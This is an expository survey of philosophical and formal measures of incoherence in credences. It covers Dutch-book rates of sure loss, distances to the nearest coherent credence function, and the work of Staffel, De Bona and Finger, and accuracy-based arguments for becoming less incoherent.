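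The rate can also be very high for someone who is reasonably ignorant of mathematics. The person discussed earlier has credence 0.1 in each of the ten digits. If the right digit is 7, a bettor who knows this can buy a $1 ticket on 7 from her for 10 cents, and she is sure to lose 90 cents. Measured by the sum of the stakes, her rate is 0.9, while someone who is certain that the digit is 3 has a rate of 1. The reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A has a rate of only 0.1, although she could quickly find her mistake. A bettor needs only the reasoner's prices to exploit the 0.6s, but has to compute the digit to exploit the 0.1s. The rate does not include the effort of that computation or of the reasoner's own thinking, which was Savage's original concern.

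## Incoherence measured by distance from the nearest coherent credences

We can also measure incoherence without a bettor, by how much a reasoner would have to change her credences to make them coherent. Philosophers and computer scientists worked on such measures separately, and some of the measures equal the rates of sure loss.

### Comparing the coherent parts

Zynda ranks incoherent credence functions by their coherent parts. Suppose a reasoner has coherent credences about the weather but credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. Her weather credences remain coherent if we add her credence in A and leave out her credence in not-A. The more of a credence function is coherent, the closer it comes to the ideal. This gives an order rather than a number, and if one part counts as larger than another only when it contains it, some credence functions can't be ranked against each other. For example,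 the order doesn't rank a reasoner whose only mistakes are about politics against one whose only mistakes are about football.

The approach also ignores the size of a mistake. It cannot distinguish credences of 0.6 in both A and not-A from credences of 0.99 in both, because in each case the credences are coherent individually but not together.

Some comparisons produce an implausible ranking rather than a tie. Suppose a reasoner has opinions on fifty unrelated statements and their negations, and each pair of credences adds up to 1.0001 because of rounding. Another reasoner is coherent about forty-nine of the pairs but is certain of both the fiftieth statement and its negation. The second reasoner counts as more coherent, because their credences are coherent on every set of statements where the first reasoner's are, and on many other sets too.

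Zynda noted this in a footnote. He thought numerical closeness to a probability function was a separate sense of comparative coherence that was also worth developing. Julia Staffel disagrees about which sense matters. In *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (2015), she argues that when we ask how far someone is from perfect coherence, we naturally care about the size of the numerical differences, which Zynda's order leaves out.

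### Overall incoherence

Staffel wants to measure what she calls the overall degree of incoherence, to which every mistake in a credence function contributes. She tests proposed measures on pairs of credence functions where one seems clearly worse than the other.

One of her cases compares a reasoner who is incoherent about one question with a reasoner who makes the same mistake about a second, unrelated question as well. Suppose the first has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, and 0.5 in both B and not-B, while the second has credence 0.6 in all four. The second seems more incoherent, but both have a rate of 0.1 if we divide the sure loss by the sum of the stakes. The bettor can take 20 cents from the second reasoner on each question, but needs $2 of stakes each time, so the rate is 0.4/4, the same as the first reasoner's 0.2/2.

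This happens because merging two Dutch books adds their losses and adds their stakes, so the new rate always lies between the two old ones. The bettor therefore never gains by adding a Dutch book with a lower rate. In Staffel's example, a reasoner has credence 0.6 in a statement, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a logical truth. The first two credences allow a sure loss of 10 cents on $2 of stakes, a rate of 0.05. The third allows a sure loss of 10 cents on $1, a rate of 0.1. All three together give a rate of 0.2/3 ≈ 0.067, so the bettor does best to bet only on the logical truth.

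Correcting the first two credences would therefore leave her rate unchanged. Staffel calls this the swamping problem, because the rate reflects only the worst Dutch book, and concludes that the measure cannot show whether a piece of reasoning has improved someone's credences. The measure can also rank reasoners in the wrong order. A reasoner with credence 0.59 in both sides of ten unrelated questions has a rate of 0.09, lower than someone with credence 0.6 in both sides of a single question. With $1 tickets, a bettor could take $1.80 from the first reasoner and 20 cents from the second.

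The same problem arises if we divide the sure loss by the sum of either side's possible losses, because those rates combine in the same way. Staffel prefers to divide it by the largest stake. With this measure, the reasoner who makes the same mistake twice has a rate of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the one who makes it once. The reasoner with three incoherent credences has a rate of 0.2, which falls to 0.1 if she corrects the first two.

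Adding up mistakes counts against people with more opinions, who have more opportunities to make them. A reasoner with credence 0.51 in both sides of twenty unrelated questions has a rate of 0.4, twice that of a reasoner with 0.6 in both sides of one question, although none of her individual mistakes is serious. Dividing by the number of statements would prevent this, but then she could lower her rate just by forming coherent opinions about other things. Staffel's measure is better suited to assessing how much incoherence a credence function contains than how careless the reasoner is.

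### Three distances

To define a distance, write $c_i$ for the reasoner's credence in statement $i$ and $p_i$ for the credence that some coherent function assigns to it. Three common ways of measuring how far apart they are:

$$d_1 = \sum_i |c_i - p_i|, \qquad d_\infty = \max_i |c_i - p_i|, \qquad d_2^2 = \sum_i (c_i - p_i)^2$$

We can measure how far a person's credences are from a coherent credence function by the sum of the absolute differences (Manhattan distance), the largest difference, or the squared distance. On each measure, the degree of incoherence is the distance to the nearest coherent function.

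Suppose someone has credence 0.6 in both A and not-A. A coherent credence function assigns $t$ to A and $1-t$ to not-A, so it differs from these credences by $|0.6 - t|$ on A and $|t - 0.4|$ on not-A.

- The sum of the differences is 0.2 for every $t$ from 0.4 to 0.6, and larger for any other $t$.
- The largest difference is smallest at $t = 0.5$, where it is 0.1.
- The squared distance is also smallest at $t = 0.5$, where it is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02.

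Several coherent credence functions minimize the sum of the differences from (0.6, 0.6), including (0.6, 0.4), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). Of these three, only (0.5, 0.5) accuracy-dominates (0.6, 0.6), so moving to a nearest coherent function by this measure does not guarantee a gain in accuracy.

The first two figures match the rates we get by dividing by the largest stake and by the sum of the stakes. The same holds for the reasoner with credence 0.4 in each of three alternatives, where the sum of the differences is 0.2 and the largest difference is 0.067. The sum of the differences corresponds to Staffel's preferred rate.

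### Why sure loss and distance agree

De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, use the duality theory of linear programming to prove that the figures always match. They note that Robert Nau mentioned similar results in 1981.

Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of $1 tickets on statement $i$ that the reasoner buys (negative if she sells), and $w_i$ the truth value of the statement in world $w$. Her loss in that world is $\sum_i \lambda_i(c_i - w_i)$. The bettor wants the largest $\ell$ for which

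$$\ell \le \sum_i \lambda_i\,(c_i - w_i) \quad \text{in every world } w$$

when every $\lambda_i$ is between −1 and 1. This is a linear program, a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. Each linear program has a dual, which looks for the lowest ceiling on the answer that we can prove by adding up the constraints with suitable weights.

There is one constraint for each world. Give each world a weight of zero or more, so that the weights add up to 1, and take the weighted sum of the constraints. The left side is still $\ell$. On the right, each truth value $w_i$ turns into a weighted average of truth values, which we can call $p_i$. By de Finetti's result, these averages form a coherent credence function, and we can get any coherent function by choosing the right weights. Therefore

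$$\ell \;\le\; \sum_i \lambda_i\,(c_i - p_i) \;\le\; \sum_i |c_i - p_i|$$

The last step holds because no stake is larger than 1. The sure loss therefore cannot exceed the distance from the reasoner's credences to any coherent function. By the strong duality theorem, the largest sure loss the bettor can cause equals the distance to the nearest coherent function if both problems have solutions. They do, because the bettor can always choose not to bet, and at least one coherent function always exists.

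If the bettor instead has $1 to divide among all the bets, the sizes of the $\lambda_i$ add up to at most 1. The middle expression is then at most the largest of the differences $|c_i - p_i|$, and by the same theorem the sure loss equals the smallest possible value of that largest difference.

We can check both results in the running example without the theorem. The sure loss on $1 tickets is 20 cents, and the coherent credences (0.5, 0.5) are at a distance of 0.2. The sure loss from a Dutch book can't exceed the distance to any coherent function, so 20 cents is the largest possible sure loss and 0.2 is the smallest possible distance. With 50 cents on each statement, the sure loss is 10 cents, and the largest difference from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.1.

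The argument also covers the square root of the squared distance. If the squared stakes can sum to at most 1, the bettor should stake about 71 cents on each statement. The sure loss is then about 14 cents, which matches the square root of 0.02, about 0.14.

The rates based on possible losses are also distances, but in percentages. A credence of 0.6 in A implies a lower limit of 0.6 on the probability of A and an upper limit of 0.4 on the probability of not-A. De Bona and Finger show that if we divide by the sum of the reasoner's possible losses, her rate is the smallest percentage by which she could cut all her lower limits to become coherent. In the example, she has to cut them from 0.6 to 0.5, a decrease of 16.7%, which matches the rate of 0.167 we found earlier. If we divide by the bettor's possible losses, the rate is the smallest percentage by which she could raise all her upper limits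 to become coherent. She has to raise them from 0.4 to 0.5, an increase of 25%, which matches the earlier rate of 0.25.

An early version of Staffel's measure shows why the bettor needs to be able to stake less than the full dollar. It allowed only stakes of exactly $1 or nothing. De Bona and Finger found a counterexample with these credences:

- 0.3 in A
- 0.3 in B
- 0.3 in "A and B"
- 0.2 in "exactly one of A and B"

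The four credences are incoherent because the probabilities of A and B must add up to twice the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "exactly one", but here the two totals are 0.6 and 0.8. But none of the sixteen ways of betting exactly $1 for or against each of the four statements makes the agent lose in every world, and any three of the credences are coherent on their own.

With smaller stakes, a bettor can make a Dutch book against her by selling her one ticket on "A and B" and half a ticket on "exactly one", and buying half a ticket on each of A and B from her. The payouts cancel in every world, but she has paid 40 cents and received 30. Her sure loss of 10 cents equals her distance from coherence, 0.1, since she could become coherent by lowering her credence in "A and B" from 0.3 to 0.2.

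Conditional credences complicate the match between loss and distance. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.1 in B, and conditional credences of 0.9 in A given B and 0.9 in not-A given B. In De Bona and Finger's logic, conditional credences are unconstrained if the condition has probability 0, so she can become coherent by lowering her credence in B to 0, a change of 0.1. But a bettor can force her to lose at most 8 cents. To do this, the bettor sells her both conditional tickets and 0.8 of a ticket on B. The conditional tickets are refunded if B is false. She then loses 8 cents whether or not B is true.

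De Bona and Finger restore the match by using a measure proposed by the computer scientist Nico Potyka, which in effect multiplies an error in a conditional credence by the probability of the condition. In this example it gives 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Some researchers had objected that distances between conditional probabilities are only geometry and have no meaning. The betting result answers this objection for Potyka's measure, but not for the unweighted distance.

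Duality also gives us a way to calculate the degree of incoherence, but this can take a lot of computing. The linear program has a variable for every world, and the worlds soon become too numerous to list. Deciding whether credences are coherent is an NP-complete problem, so no known method solves every case quickly. Measuring incoherence is at least as hard, since a degree of zero means the credences are coherent. De Bona and Finger report that algorithms introducing worlds only as needed can handle thousands of probabilities, and that finding the sum of the differences takes about as much work as checking coherence. A reasoner who is incoherent because she has too little time to check her credences will usually not have time to measure her incoherence either.

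### Inconsistent knowledge bases

De Bona and Finger came to these questions from artificial intelligence, where a knowledge base is a collection of statements from which a program draws conclusions. If the statements have probabilities, they may come from several experts or from different samples of data, and they are often inconsistent. Before the program can use them, someone has to repair them, and it helps to know how bad the inconsistency is. The computer scientist Matthias Thimm proposed conditions for a measure of this, adapting earlier work by Anthony Hunter and Sébastien Konieczny on ordinary logic. De Bona and Finger show that no measure can meet three of them together:

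- Consistency: the measure is zero if the probabilities are coherent, and only then.
- Independence: removing a probability that plays no part in any minimal conflict leaves the measure unchanged. (A minimal conflict is an incoherent set that becomes coherent if we remove any one of its members.)
- Continuity: a small change in the probabilities makes only a small change in the measure.

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6 for "A and B", 0.5 for "A and not B", and 0.8 for A. The first two are incoherent together because they imply that A has a probability of 1.1. Either of them is coherent with 0.8 for A. The only minimal conflict is therefore between the first two, so independence requires the three probabilities to be exactly as incoherent as the first two alone.

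As the 0.6 is lowered towards 0.5, the minimal conflict stays the same, so independence still applies. The first two probabilities become coherent when both are 0.5, so by continuity and consistency their degree of incoherence shrinks to zero as they approach that point. The degree for all three must then shrink to zero as well. But 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8 are incoherent, because the first two imply that A is certain. By consistency, the degree for all three is above zero at that point, so the measure is not continuous.

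The sum of the differences avoids the jump by violating independence. At the start, the sum is 0.1 for the first two probabilities and 0.3 for all three. At the end, it is 0 for the first two and 0.2 for all three.

De Bona and Finger give up independence for a convincing reason. The condition comes from ordinary logic, where we repair an inconsistent set by deleting statements and never have to delete one that is outside every minimal conflict. With probabilities, we can also adjust the values. Lowering 0.6 to 0.5 makes the first two probabilities coherent, but they still conflict with 0.8 for A. The third probability looked harmless only because the test assumed that we would delete one of the others.

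They replace independence with a weaker condition that applies only to probabilities compatible with every possible repair. A repair widens exact probabilities into ranges. In the example, one minimal repair widens 0.6 to 0.55–0.6, 0.5 to 0.45–0.5, and 0.8 to 0.8–1. None of the three original probabilities is compatible with this repair, so the condition does not apply to any of them. It would apply to a fourth entry stating that B has a probability between 0.3 and 0.8.

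All the distances in the family that includes $d_1$, $d_\infty$ and the square root of $d_2^2$ meet the weaker condition, consistency and continuity, and none of them falls when we add another probability. Within this family, the incoherence of separate conflicts adds up only under $d_1$, the sum of the differences, and only $d_\infty$, the largest difference, never exceeds 1. For example, a credence of 0.9 in a logical truth and a credence of 0.1 in a contradiction are each 0.1 away from coherence. Together they are 0.2 away by the sum, 0.14 by the square root of the squared distance and 0.1 by the largest difference. This supports Staffel's choice of the sum, if we agree with her that separate mistakes should add up. Anyone who wants a score between 0 and 1 has to use the largest difference and accept swamping.

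### Opposite rankings

Staffel (2019) points out in *Unsettled Thoughts* that different distance measures can give incompatible rankings of incoherence. Suppose three reasoners have credences in A, in not-A, and in each ticket winning in a ten-ticket lottery with exactly one winner. The first has 0.6 in both A and not-A but is coherent about the lottery, with credence 0.10 in each ticket. The other two have 0.5 in both A and not-A, but one has 0.13 in each ticket and the other 0.15.

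| Distance to the nearest coherent credences | 0.6 in A and not-A | 0.13 in each ticket | 0.15 in each ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the differences | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Largest difference | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Squared distance | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.025 |

The reasoner with 0.13 in each ticket is more incoherent than the one with 0.6 in both A and not-A if we measure by the sum of the differences, but less incoherent if we measure by the largest difference or the squared distance. If she has 0.15 in each ticket instead, she is more incoherent by the squared distance too, and less incoherent only by the largest difference. Many small differences count heavily in a sum, count for less when squared, and count no more than a single difference of the same size when we look only at the largest.

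The rankings differ because they correspond to different limits on a bettor's stakes. A bettor who can stake $1 on every statement takes 30 cents from the reasoner with 0.13 in each ticket and 20 cents from the one with 0.6 in A and not-A. If the bettor can stake only $1 in total, they take 3 cents from the first reasoner and 10 cents from the second.

De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, suggest first identifying something valuable about coherent credences, then choosing a distance measure such that a reasoner gets more of that value as the distance shrinks. If the value is safety from sure loss, they use the sum of the differences. That choice depends on capping each bet separately. If the total stake were capped instead, the same value would lead us to use the largest difference.

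## The accuracy case for becoming less incoherent

If we care about accuracy, we can use the inaccuracy measure itself to define distance from coherence, as De Bona and Staffel (2017) do in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*. Accuracy-firsters hold that accuracy is what makes credences good as credences, and they try to derive every other requirement on credences from it. They already have the theorem that, for any incoherent credence function, some coherent one accuracy-dominates it. But that theorem only shows a benefit from becoming fully coherent, and De Bona and Staffel ask whether a reasoner also gains by becoming less incoherent.

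### From a score to a divergence

Let $s(1,c)$ be the penalty for having credence $c$ in a true statement, and $s(0,c)$ the penalty for having it in a false one. Suppose the statement has probability $p$. We can work out the expected penalty for credence $c$ and subtract the expected penalty for credence $p$:

$$d(p,c) = p\,\big[s(1,c)-s(1,p)\big] + (1-p)\,\big[s(0,c)-s(0,p)\big]$$

*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes this quantity as the expected excess penalty for predicting $c$ when the true probability is $p$. If the inaccuracy measure is strictly proper, the excess is zero when $c = p$ and positive otherwise, so it can serve as a divergence.

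For squared error, the formula simplifies to $(p-c)^2$. The forecaster with credence 0.6 in an event expects an excess penalty of 0.0025, the square of 0.05, if she reports 0.65. Under absolute error, the excess penalty for the same report is 0.47 − 0.48 = −0.01. A distance can't be negative, which is why De Bona and Staffel need strict propriety.

To compare two whole credence functions, we add up the excess penalties for the separate statements. The degree of incoherence of a credence function $c$ is then its divergence from the nearest coherent credences:

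$$I(c) = \min_{p \text{ coherent}} d(p,c)$$

The order of $p$ and $c$ matters because the coherent function provides the probabilities used to calculate the expectation. For the reasoner with credence 0.6 in both A and not-A, the nearest coherent credences are (0.5, 0.5) under both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Her degree of incoherence is 0.02 under the Brier score and about 0.041 under the logarithmic score.

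Hess and Levine prove that the nearest coherent credence function is unique whenever some coherent function is at a finite divergence from the agent's credences. The sum of the differences does not guarantee uniqueness. The finite-divergence condition matters only for measures with unlimited penalties, such as the logarithmic score, under which someone certain of both A and not-A is infinitely incoherent. Under the Brier score, her degree of incoherence is 0.5.

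The nearest coherent credences can depend on the inaccuracy measure. Suppose a reasoner has credence 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A. Under the Brier score, she reaches the nearest coherent credences by subtracting 0.05 from each, which gives 0.85 and 0.15. Under the logarithmic score, she divides both odds by the same factor. Her odds are 9 to 1 on A and 1 to 4 on not-A, and dividing each by 1.5 gives 6 to 1 and 1 to 6, or credences of about 0.857 and 0.143.

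The measures also differ in how heavily they weight errors near 0 and 1. For a statement and its negation, the Brier degree of incoherence is half the square of the difference between the sum of the two credences and 1. The credences (0.55, 0.55) and (0.9, 0.2) both sum to 1.1, so both have a degree of 0.005. Under the logarithmic score, their degrees are about 0.010 and 0.020. Anyone who thinks the step from 0.01 to 0.02 is a bigger change of opinion than the step from 0.50 to 0.51 will find the logarithmic version more natural.

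### Every point on the way is an improvement

De Bona and Staffel's main result concerns the straight line from a reasoner's credences to the nearest coherent ones. Let $c$ be her credences, $c^*$ the nearest coherent credences, and $t$ the fraction of the way she moves, so that she ends up with

$$c_t = (1-t)\,c + t\,c^*$$

The inaccuracy measure has to be additive, continuous and strictly proper, as in the dominance theorem, and also convex. Convexity means that the penalty for a weighted average of two credences is at most the same weighted average of their penalties. If the measure meets these conditions and $c$ is incoherent, then for every $t$ above 0, $c_t$ is less incoherent than $c$ and more accurate in every possible world.

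The proof has two steps. The first shows that $c^*$ itself is more accurate than $c$ in every world, by at least the degree of incoherence $I(c)$. Write $S(c,w)$ for the total penalty of $c$ in world $w$, and $E_p(c)$ for its expected total penalty when we take the probabilities from $p$, so that $d(p,c) = E_p(c) - E_p(p)$. Pick any world $w$ and move from $c^*$ a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way towards it:

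$$p_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,c^* + \varepsilon\,w$$

The function $p_\varepsilon$ is a weighted average of a coherent function and a world, so it is coherent too. Since $c^*$ is the coherent function nearest to $c$, we have $d(p_\varepsilon,c) \ge d(c^*,c)$.

Since the measure is additive, we can split an expectation under $p_\varepsilon$ into an expectation under $c^*$, with weight $1-\varepsilon$, and a penalty in world $w$, with weight $\varepsilon$. By strict propriety, $c^*$ expects itself to do at least as well as $p_\varepsilon$. These two facts give

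$$d(p_\varepsilon,c) \;\le\; (1-\varepsilon)\,d(c^*,c) + \varepsilon\,\big[S(c,w)-S(p_\varepsilon,w)\big]$$

Because the left side is at least $d(c^*,c)$, we can subtract $(1-\varepsilon)\,d(c^*,c)$ from both sides and divide by $\varepsilon$. The result is that $d(c^*,c)$ is at most $S(c,w)-S(p_\varepsilon,w)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero, $p_\varepsilon$ approaches $c^*$, and since the measure is continuous,

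$$S(c^*,w) \;\le\; S(c,w) - d(c^*,c)$$

Predd and colleagues used this inequality to prove the dominance theorem. The last term is positive because $c$ is incoherent and so differs from $c^*$.

The second step uses convexity. In any world, the penalty for $c_t$ is at most the weighted average of the penalties for $c$ and $c^*$, so

$$S(c_t,w) \;\le\; (1-t)\,S(c,w) + t\,S(c^*,w) \;\le\; S(c,w) - t\,I(c)$$

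A reasoner who moves a fraction $t$ of the way therefore gains at least $t\,I(c)$ in accuracy, whatever the world is like. Her incoherence falls as well. If we take the expectation of this inequality under $c^*$, we find that the divergence from $c^*$ to $c_t$ is at most $(1-t)\,I(c)$. Her degree of incoherence is no greater than this, because it is the divergence from the closest coherent function.

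Suppose the reasoner with credences (0.6, 0.6) moves halfway to (0.5, 0.5), so that her new credences are (0.55, 0.55). Her Brier score falls from 0.52 to 0.2025 + 0.3025 = 0.505 whether or not A is true. This is a gain of 0.015, while the proof guarantees at least 0.01. Her degree of incoherence falls from 0.02 to 0.005, while the proof guarantees only a fall to 0.01. The first half of the move gives her three quarters of the available improvement because squared error penalizes large mistakes disproportionately.

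The result compares each point on the line with the starting point. Under the Brier score we can also compare the points with each other, because $c^*$ remains the nearest coherent function as the reasoner moves towards it. The result therefore applies again from each new point, and every further step towards $c^*$ improves her accuracy in every world. This isn't true of every convex measure. The table gives the logarithmic score for a reasoner who starts from (0.9, 0.2).

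| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| Start: (0.900, 0.200) | 0.329 | 3.912 |
| Halfway: (0.879, 0.171) | 0.318 | 3.872 |
| Nearest coherent: (0.857, 0.143) | 0.308 | 3.892 |

Both moves leave her more accurate than she was at the start, whether A is true or false. But if A is false, she loses a little accuracy in the second half of the journey. She could avoid this by finding the nearest coherent credences again after each step, since they change slightly as she moves.

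### Why the measure has to be convex

The dominance theorem doesn't need this convexity assumption. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both convex, but the spherical score is strictly proper and continuous without being convex, as Konek (2022) points out in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. Its penalty for a credence of $c$ in a true statement is $1 - c/\sqrt{c^2+(1-c)^2}$, so credences of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 get penalties of 1, 0.890 and 0.757. If the score were convex, the penalty for 0.1 would be at most 0.879, the average of the other two.

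De Bona and Staffel's result can fail for such a measure. Under the spherical score, the nearest coherent credences to (0.9, 0.2) are about (0.847, 0.153). A reasoner who moves a tenth of the way there in a straight line has credences of about (0.895, 0.195), and if A is false, her penalty rises from 1.6470 to 1.6471. The increase is tiny, and by the halfway point her penalty is lower than when she started, whether A is true or false.

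Whether this matters depends on whether an acceptable inaccuracy measure can be non-convex. Joyce's original argument for probabilism assumed that it can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* lists strict convexity among his 1998 conditions. Under a convex measure, tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower a credence by a fixed amount never improves accuracy on average. Under the spherical score, someone with credence 0.1 in a statement that happens to be true would do better on average by tossing the coin and moving to 0 or 0.2 than by staying at 0.1. Rewarding this seems strange, though she couldn't know that she was in this position, and she would still expect the gamble to make her less accurate. Konek calls convexity controversial and thinks Joyce's later considerations in its favour leave the matter open.

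### When the measures conflict

De Bona and Staffel show that, for suitable combinations of measures, the claim that more accurate credences are better is compatible with the claim that less incoherent credences are better. If we derive the divergence from the inaccuracy measure, a reasoner can't become more accurate in every world and also more incoherent. Suppose one credence function is more accurate than another in every world. Every coherent function then expects the first to be more accurate, so the first has a smaller divergence from every coherent function, and therefore a smaller degree of incoherence.

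The claims aren't equivalent, because a less incoherent reasoner need not be more accurate, as the move from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.6, 0.4) showed.

If we take the incoherence measure from somewhere else, the two claims can contradict each other. Consider again the three reasoners with credences in A, not-A and the ten lottery tickets. Each of them has the same Brier score in every world, whichever ticket wins:

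- 1.420 for the reasoner with 0.6 in A and not-A
- 1.409 for the reasoner with 0.13 in each ticket
- 1.425 for the reasoner with 0.15 in each ticket

Each reasoner's Brier score is 1.40 plus the squared distance from their credences to the nearest coherent credences, so both measures rank the three reasoners in the same order.

The sum of the differences and the largest difference both conflict with the Brier score here. The reasoner with 0.13 in each ticket is more incoherent by the sum than the one with 0.6 in A and not-A (0.30 against 0.20), although she is more accurate in every world. The reasoner with 0.15 in each ticket is less incoherent by the largest difference than the one with 0.6 (0.05 against 0.10), although she is less accurate in every world.

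Conflicts can also arise when accuracy and incoherence are measured with different strictly proper scores. Suppose one reasoner has credence 0.56 in both A and not-A, 0.85 in B and 0.15 in not-B. Another has 0.5 in both A and not-A, 0.9 in B and 0.2 in not-B. The second reasoner's Brier score is lower, and so better, by 0.0022 in every world. But she is more incoherent by the logarithmic score, at about 0.020 against 0.015.

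De Bona and Staffel treat such conflicts as evidence against one of the two measures. A conflict doesn't show which one to give up, so we need an independent reason to trust one over the other. The choice is easy for absolute error, which ranks someone who is certain that a die will land on none of its six faces as more accurate than someone with sensible credences about the die. Any incoherence measure that gives zero only to coherent credences ranks the two people the other way round, and hardly anyone would defend the certainties. An accuracy-firster who is committed to the Brier score can argue in the same way that the sum of the differences is the wrong measure of incoherence.

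This conclusion is awkward for anyone who also cares about Dutch books, because the sum of the differences is exactly the amount a bettor can take from the reasoner with stakes of up to $1 per statement.

### More accuracy and smaller sure losses

Accuracy and avoiding sure loss lead to different measures of incoherence, but De Bona and Staffel showed in 2018 that a reasoner doesn't have to choose between them. She can always move toward coherence in a way that makes her more accurate in every world and also reduces her sure losses.

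The straight line to the nearest coherent credences is such a path. We already know that it improves accuracy if the measure is convex. For sure losses, we can use the fact that the stake-based rates are distances to the nearest coherent function. Let $p$ be the coherent function nearest to $c$ by the relevant distance, which need not be $c^*$. When the reasoner moves from $c$ to $c_t$, move from $p$ the same fraction of the way to $c^*$. The point we reach, $p_t = (1-t)\,p + t\,c^*$, is coherent, and

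$$c_t - p_t = (1-t)\,(c-p)$$

Every difference between the reasoner's credences and this coherent function has shrunk by the fraction $t$, and so have the sum of the differences and the largest difference. The largest sure loss the bettor can impose on her therefore falls by at least the same fraction under either limit on stakes. If she moves halfway to the coherent function, the bettor can take at most half as much from her as before.

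Konek gives the example of a reasoner with credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The table shows what happens as her credences move towards (0.5, 0.5), with the rate of sure loss measured by the sum of the stakes.

| Credence in each | Brier score in both worlds | Rate of sure loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.680 | 0.30 |
| 0.21 | 0.668 | 0.29 |
| 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |

The part of the proof about sure losses works for any coherent target, so moving from (0.6, 0.6) towards (0.6, 0.4) also reduces the reasoner's sure loss. But the part about accuracy requires the target to be more accurate than her present credences in every world. The nearest coherent function under the matching divergence always meets this requirement.

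Moving along the line also avoids the swamping problem. The reasoner with credence 0.6 in a statement, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a logical truth couldn't lower her rate by correcting only the first two credences. Moving along the line corrects all three at once. Halfway to the nearest coherent credences, she has 0.575, 0.475 and 0.95, and her rate, measured by the sum of the stakes, has fallen from 0.1 to 0.05.

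The result doesn't extend to the rates that divide the loss by one side's possible losses. If a reasoner raises her credence in a logical truth from 0.5 to 0.9, her Brier score for that statement falls from 0.25 to 0.01. But in both cases, a bettor who buys the ticket from her makes her lose the most she could, so her rate stays at 1 until she is certain of the statement.

The 2018 result also does not remove the conflicts between measures. The Brier score and the sum of the differences still rank the lottery reasoners in opposite orders, because neither reasoner's credences lie on the other's path to coherence. De Bona and Staffel showed that someone who wants both benefits can always get more of both.

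### Choosing a distance by what it is good for

Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* uses a general method for both cases. We start with a requirement of rationality, such as coherence, and identify a value that justifies it, meaning one that a reasoner promotes as well as possible if and only if she meets the requirement. Next, we identify how a reasoner can have more or less of this value. Finally, we choose a measure of distance from the requirement such that she gets more of the value as she comes closer to meeting it.

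The method matters because some goods aren't available in parts. As Jackson (2021) explains in *Settling the Unsettled*, a critical notice of the book, Staffel's example is a dream job, since being the second-best candidate brings no benefit. Staffel claims that rationality is instead like learning a language, where every improvement is useful even to someone who will never be fluent.

She supports it by asking what credences are for. One function is to guide action, and here she appeals to Dutch books, since more incoherent reasoners stand to lose more when bets are standardized. Another is to represent the world, and here she appeals to accuracy, using her results with De Bona. The choice between Manhattan distance, squared distance and the other candidates then depends on these functions rather than on geometric taste. A concern about sure losses with capped bets favours Manhattan distance,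 while a concern for the Brier score favours squared distance.

However, the method ranks reasoners only once we have chosen how to measure the value. Two people who care only about accuracy can disagree about whether (0.9, 0.2) is more incoherent than (0.55, 0.55) if one uses the logarithmic score and the other the Brier score. Staffel has moved the disagreement from distances to inaccuracy measures. This is progress because philosophers have arguments about what makes a good inaccuracy measure, but had very few about which distance to use.

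Many Bayesians think rationality also requires more than coherence, such as having equal credence in outcomes that the evidence supports equally. Staffel considers two ways to extend the method to such norms. On the bundle strategy, we measure the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the norms together. On the piecemeal strategy, we measure the distance from satisfying each norm separately and then combine the results.

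Suppose a reasoner who has no evidence favouring heads or tails has credence 0.7 in heads and 0.5 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are (0.6, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.02. If rationality also requires equal credences, only (0.5, 0.5) is permissible, and the squared distance to it is 0.04. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in both is at a squared distance of 0.02 either way, so the bundle strategy counts her as less irrational than the first reasoner. On the piecemeal strategy, the two reasoners are equally incoherent, and we have to decide how much weight to give the first reasoner's unequal credences. Staffel thinks the bundle strategy has significant advantages, though she doesn't commit to it.

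The bundle strategy, however, doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy in every world. If the reasoner with 0.7 and 0.5 moves to (0.5, 0.5) and the coin lands heads, her Brier score rises from 0.34 to 0.50. If it lands tails, her score falls from 0.74 to 0.50. She gains 0.04 on average if heads and tails are equally likely. Moving to the nearest of all the coherent functions does guarantee a gain in every world, but the nearest permissible function can be a different one.

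### A standard for judging credences

Staffel says that her theory evaluates credences and can't be used to advise particular irrational thinkers on how to reason or change their minds. How a person should improve depends on what else they know, and on whether the mental effort would be better spent on something else. One set of credences can therefore be more irrational than another even if the person who holds it did nothing wrong.

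She explains this with a traditional distinction. An attitude is propositionally rational if it is rational to have, and doxastically rational if the person has it in a rational way. Two logic students might consider a logical truth that neither has proved, where one has credence 0.5 in it and the other is certain of it for no good reason. On Staffel's view, the certainty is only propositionally rational and the credence of 0.5 is only doxastically rational. The degrees of incoherence measure only propositional rationality, so the student who is certain scores better. Likewise, someone who happens to guess a remote digit of π correctly scores better than someone who has credence 0.1 in each possible value.

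Philosophers usually assume that nobody can have an attitude in a rational way unless it is a rational attitude to have. The cautious student would be a counterexample, which Jackson sees as a drawback of the view. The view also requires that everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, including those that nobody could ever work out. Jackson doubts this and suspects that the right account of evidence lies between the view that it depends entirely on a person's psychology and the view that it doesn't depend on it at all.

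Jackson is also disappointed that Staffel's theory of rationality for imperfect thinkers gives them no advice. Staffel thinks that how to improve people's reasoning is largely an empirical question for psychologists and teachers. Jackson replies that ethicists try to establish how people should act, which is a different question from how to teach children to be good. Philosophers could likewise ask what someone with given incoherent credences should do next.

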